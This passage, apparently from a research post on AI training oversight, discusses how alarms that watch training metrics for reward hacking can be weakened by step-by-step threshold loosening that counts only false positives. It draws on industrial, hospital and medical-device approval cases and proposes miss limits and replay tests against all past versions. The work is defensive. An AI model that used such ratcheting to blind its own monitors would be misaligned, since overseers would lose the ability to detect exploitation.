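None of these results measures how many real problems the alarms missed, or separates the effect of requiring approval from the effect of the initial clean-up. The standards don't encourage anyone to measure either. ISA-18.2's targets include an average of no more than six alarms an hour, or twelve at most, and *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* observes that most standards and guidelines concentrate on the operator's alarm load. A plant could meet such a target by loosening its alarms until they caught nothing, so meeting one would be poor evidence that a training team's alarms can still detect slow exploitation.

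The time and money required are easier to estimate. exida's *How much time does alarm rationalization take?*, by a consultancy that runs such reviews, gives 100 to 200 alarms a day as the commonly cited pace. At that rate, a training team could review six alarms in under half an hour and 120 in about a day. Ongoing record-keeping takes more time and money. In *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, estimated that record-keeping under its new rule would take the industry about 127,000 hours a year and cost $4 million to $6 million. It still expected net benefits of about $6 million over ten years. These were forecasts for a rule that also covers training and fatigue, so they are weak evidence about alarm records alone.

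### A rule that counts only false positives

Hospitals have also begun to formalise how they retune alarms. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied devices that track how fast fluid drips into a patient's vein. In two wards of a Chinese hospital, 99 devices produced 114,793 alerts in a year. Under the study's audit plan, two nurses independently judge whether alarms were false. If more than 30% of one type of alarm are false for two months in a row, staff adjust its threshold or the delay before it sounds, then audit it for another three months.

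This plan is better than retuning whenever someone gets annoyed, because it requires evidence and a follow-up. But both of its core indicators measure false positives and neither measures misses, so a change that reduced false positives would pass the follow-up even if the alarm had stopped detecting blocked tubes. The plan's one example of an adjustment is puzzling because it narrows the permitted deviation for high-risk drugs from 10% to 8%, which should make the alarm go off more often. Tong and colleagues report no results from the audit and acknowledge that they did not measure the false-positive rate.

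A 30% limit on the share of alarms that are false would, on its own, push thresholds very high for rare problems. Suppose hacking shifts a training metric by 2σ during 1% of steps, and the alarm checks single readings. At a threshold of 3σ, about 46% of alarms are false, which exceeds the limit. Raising the threshold to 3.4σ meets the limit but halves the chance of catching the shift on a given reading, from 16% to 8%. If hacking affects only 0.1% of steps, the threshold has to be above 4.6σ, and the chance of catching the shift on a given reading falls to about 0.4%.

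A matching limit on misses would prevent this. For example, a team could reject any retuning that misses more than 5% of the artificial rises in a replay test, or that takes more than 150 steps to catch a rise of 0.01σ per step. The right numbers depend on how much hacking the team can tolerate before someone intervenes. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the team needs a better metric or a different detector.

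### Comparing with more than the last version

Small changes can add up even with a limit on misses. Suppose a team allows any change that delays detection by no more than 30 steps, then raises the threshold of a frozen alarm from 3σ to 4σ in five equal stages. On the usual ramp of 0.01σ per step, each stage adds about 20 steps, so all five pass. After the fifth, the alarm goes off about 96 steps later than it originally did. If the team had compared each proposal with the original settings, it would have rejected the second one. This comparison is the most direct remedy for the ratchet described earlier, because it shows the total change even when nobody has noticed a miss.

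Medical regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than the previous one, and after several rounds the approved drug can be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software whose manufacturer keeps submitting updates. An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse in sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) if it was better in the other. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points in one measure and gained 1.25 in the other, alternating between the two, so every two consecutive updates made both measures worse by 1.25 points.

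A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline substantially. Policies that required each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version limited the decline. A policy that compared updates only with the original version accepted updates that lost earlier gains. As a result, it performed worst of the policies that used any test when updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better.

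An alarm has the same weakness if a team improves it and later loosens it. Suppose the team replaces a 3σ rule with a CUSUM that catches the ramp 30 steps sooner, then raises the CUSUM's limit until the gain disappears. A comparison with the original rule would show no loss. The team should therefore keep every approved version and run the replay test against all of them, which takes only computing time.

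The comparison has to use the same logs and artificial rises each time, or the team can't tell a weaker alarm from a harder test. But old logs become less representative as models and tasks change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the statistical guarantees of earlier approval methods hold only if the data distribution stays the same. A team could run each comparison on both the original logs and recent ones, and investigate any disagreement between the results.

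### Too much procedure

All this takes time from people trying to train a model, and there is evidence from software companies that formal approval can backfire. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed teams down. DORA found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches less often, which made failures more likely. DORA recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests.

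That evidence may not fully apply to alarms. When a software change fails, customers or engineers usually notice, so a team without a review board still finds out about its mistakes, but when a loosened alarm misses a problem, it gives no sign. The recommendation still suits the replay test well. When someone edits a threshold, a program could run the test automatically and attach the results to the proposed edit, and a colleague could approve the change within minutes. Most of the work would be building the test and checking that the logs are clean.

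A burdensome approval procedure could also make monitoring worse by leaving bad alarms in place, like the heart-rate limit that nobody changed for Drew and colleagues' patient. If engineers can't easily fix a noisy alarm, they may stop reading it, and the log of approved changes won't show that. The procedure should therefore be strictest for changes that could hide slow exploitation, such as adding a rolling baseline or a long persistence requirement, or disabling an alarm. Engineers should be able to make an alarm more sensitive, or return it to its last approved settings, without approval.
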